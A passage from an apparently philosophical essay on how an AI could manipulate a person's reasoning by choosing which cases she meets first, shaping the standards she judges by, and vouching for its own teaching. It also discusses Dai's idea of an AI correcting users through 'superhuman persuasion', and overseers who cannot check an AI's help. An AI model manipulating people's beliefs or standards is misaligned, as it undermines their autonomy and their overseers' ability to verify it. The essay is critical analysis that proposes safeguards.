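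Nora can proceed in this way without first having a theory of philosophy. She might test the first premise against other cases, find that she doesn't think extra happy people always improve a population, and become less confident in the premise. Or she might find that giving up any premise would commit her to something even harder to believe, and reluctantly accept the conclusion. An influence would then be manipulative if it worked by getting her to accept something that this process would lead her to give up.

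This seems a good description of how careful people reason, and it is a real answer to the claim that metaphilosophy must come first. But Nora might reach either result by following the method faithfully. Her conclusion may depend on where she starts, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers considered cases affected which principles they accepted afterwards. If the lobbyist chooses which cases Nora considers first, he may influence the equilibrium she reaches. She could guard against this by starting again with the cases in a different order, but she would still have to decide what to do if the results differed.

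### Manipulating the choice of a standard

A manipulator who can influence how someone reasons doesn't have to exploit their flaws one at a time. The cult recruiter influenced reasoning crudely, by teaching that doubt is a sin. An AI tutor could do it with lessons that many philosophers would endorse. It might teach one pupil to follow a valid argument wherever it leads, and another to distrust any clever argument for a shocking conclusion. A year later, the first pupil accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, the second rejects it, and both can explain why their reasoning was sound. To decide whether the tutor manipulated them, we need a standard for judging the lessons, but we also learned our own standard from teachers.

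Some circularity of this kind is unavoidable and usually harmless. For example, we can check our memory only by relying on other memories, and we don't conclude that we remember nothing. But normally nobody is choosing our memories for us. An AI could give someone arguments, teach her how to assess them, and tell her whether that teaching was good, and it could make all three agree. She would become more confident without gaining any evidence that any of them was right.

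Dai's proposals face the same difficulty. He suggests that an AI based on idealised humans could undo the corruption of its user "by using superhuman persuasion or some other method". The user's corrupted views would seem right by his current standards, so he would experience this as an attempt to manipulate him. Whether the AI was curing him or corrupting him again would depend on whether the idealised humans reasoned well. Dai has also suggested that AI could correct errors in people's philosophical reasoning using a true theory of metaphilosophy. A critic feared that many people would reject any such theory if it contradicted their existing beliefs, and that only tactics that could persuade them of almost anything would change their minds. Dai answered that what to do about such people is itself a philosophical question, which the theory could help to answer. The theory may help, but people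 who reject it have no reason to accept its answer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks people could deal with such problems as they arise. In his exchange with Dai, he imagined cautious overseers working with a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it. If the AI suspected that a question might corrupt them, it could put the question off until they had a theory of how values become corrupted, which it could help them develop. Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI probably couldn't help much if people had made little progress by then. Shah saw no reason why their lack of progress would prevent the AI from helping. He seems right, but Dai's argument is stronger as a point about checking the AI's help. Even if an AI were very good at metaphilosophy, people who had not solved it could be unable to tell whether it was helping or misleading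 them.

The overseers could make this less likely without a complete standard. They could consult AIs from developers with different interests, write down in advance what would change their minds, and put off irreversible decisions. The lobbyist would find it harder to manipulate Nora if she heard the best case for each answer from advisers he did not control. These precautions work best when the advisers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they all learned philosophy from the same books. The lobbyist may also try to influence which advisers Nora consults and when she decides she has heard enough.
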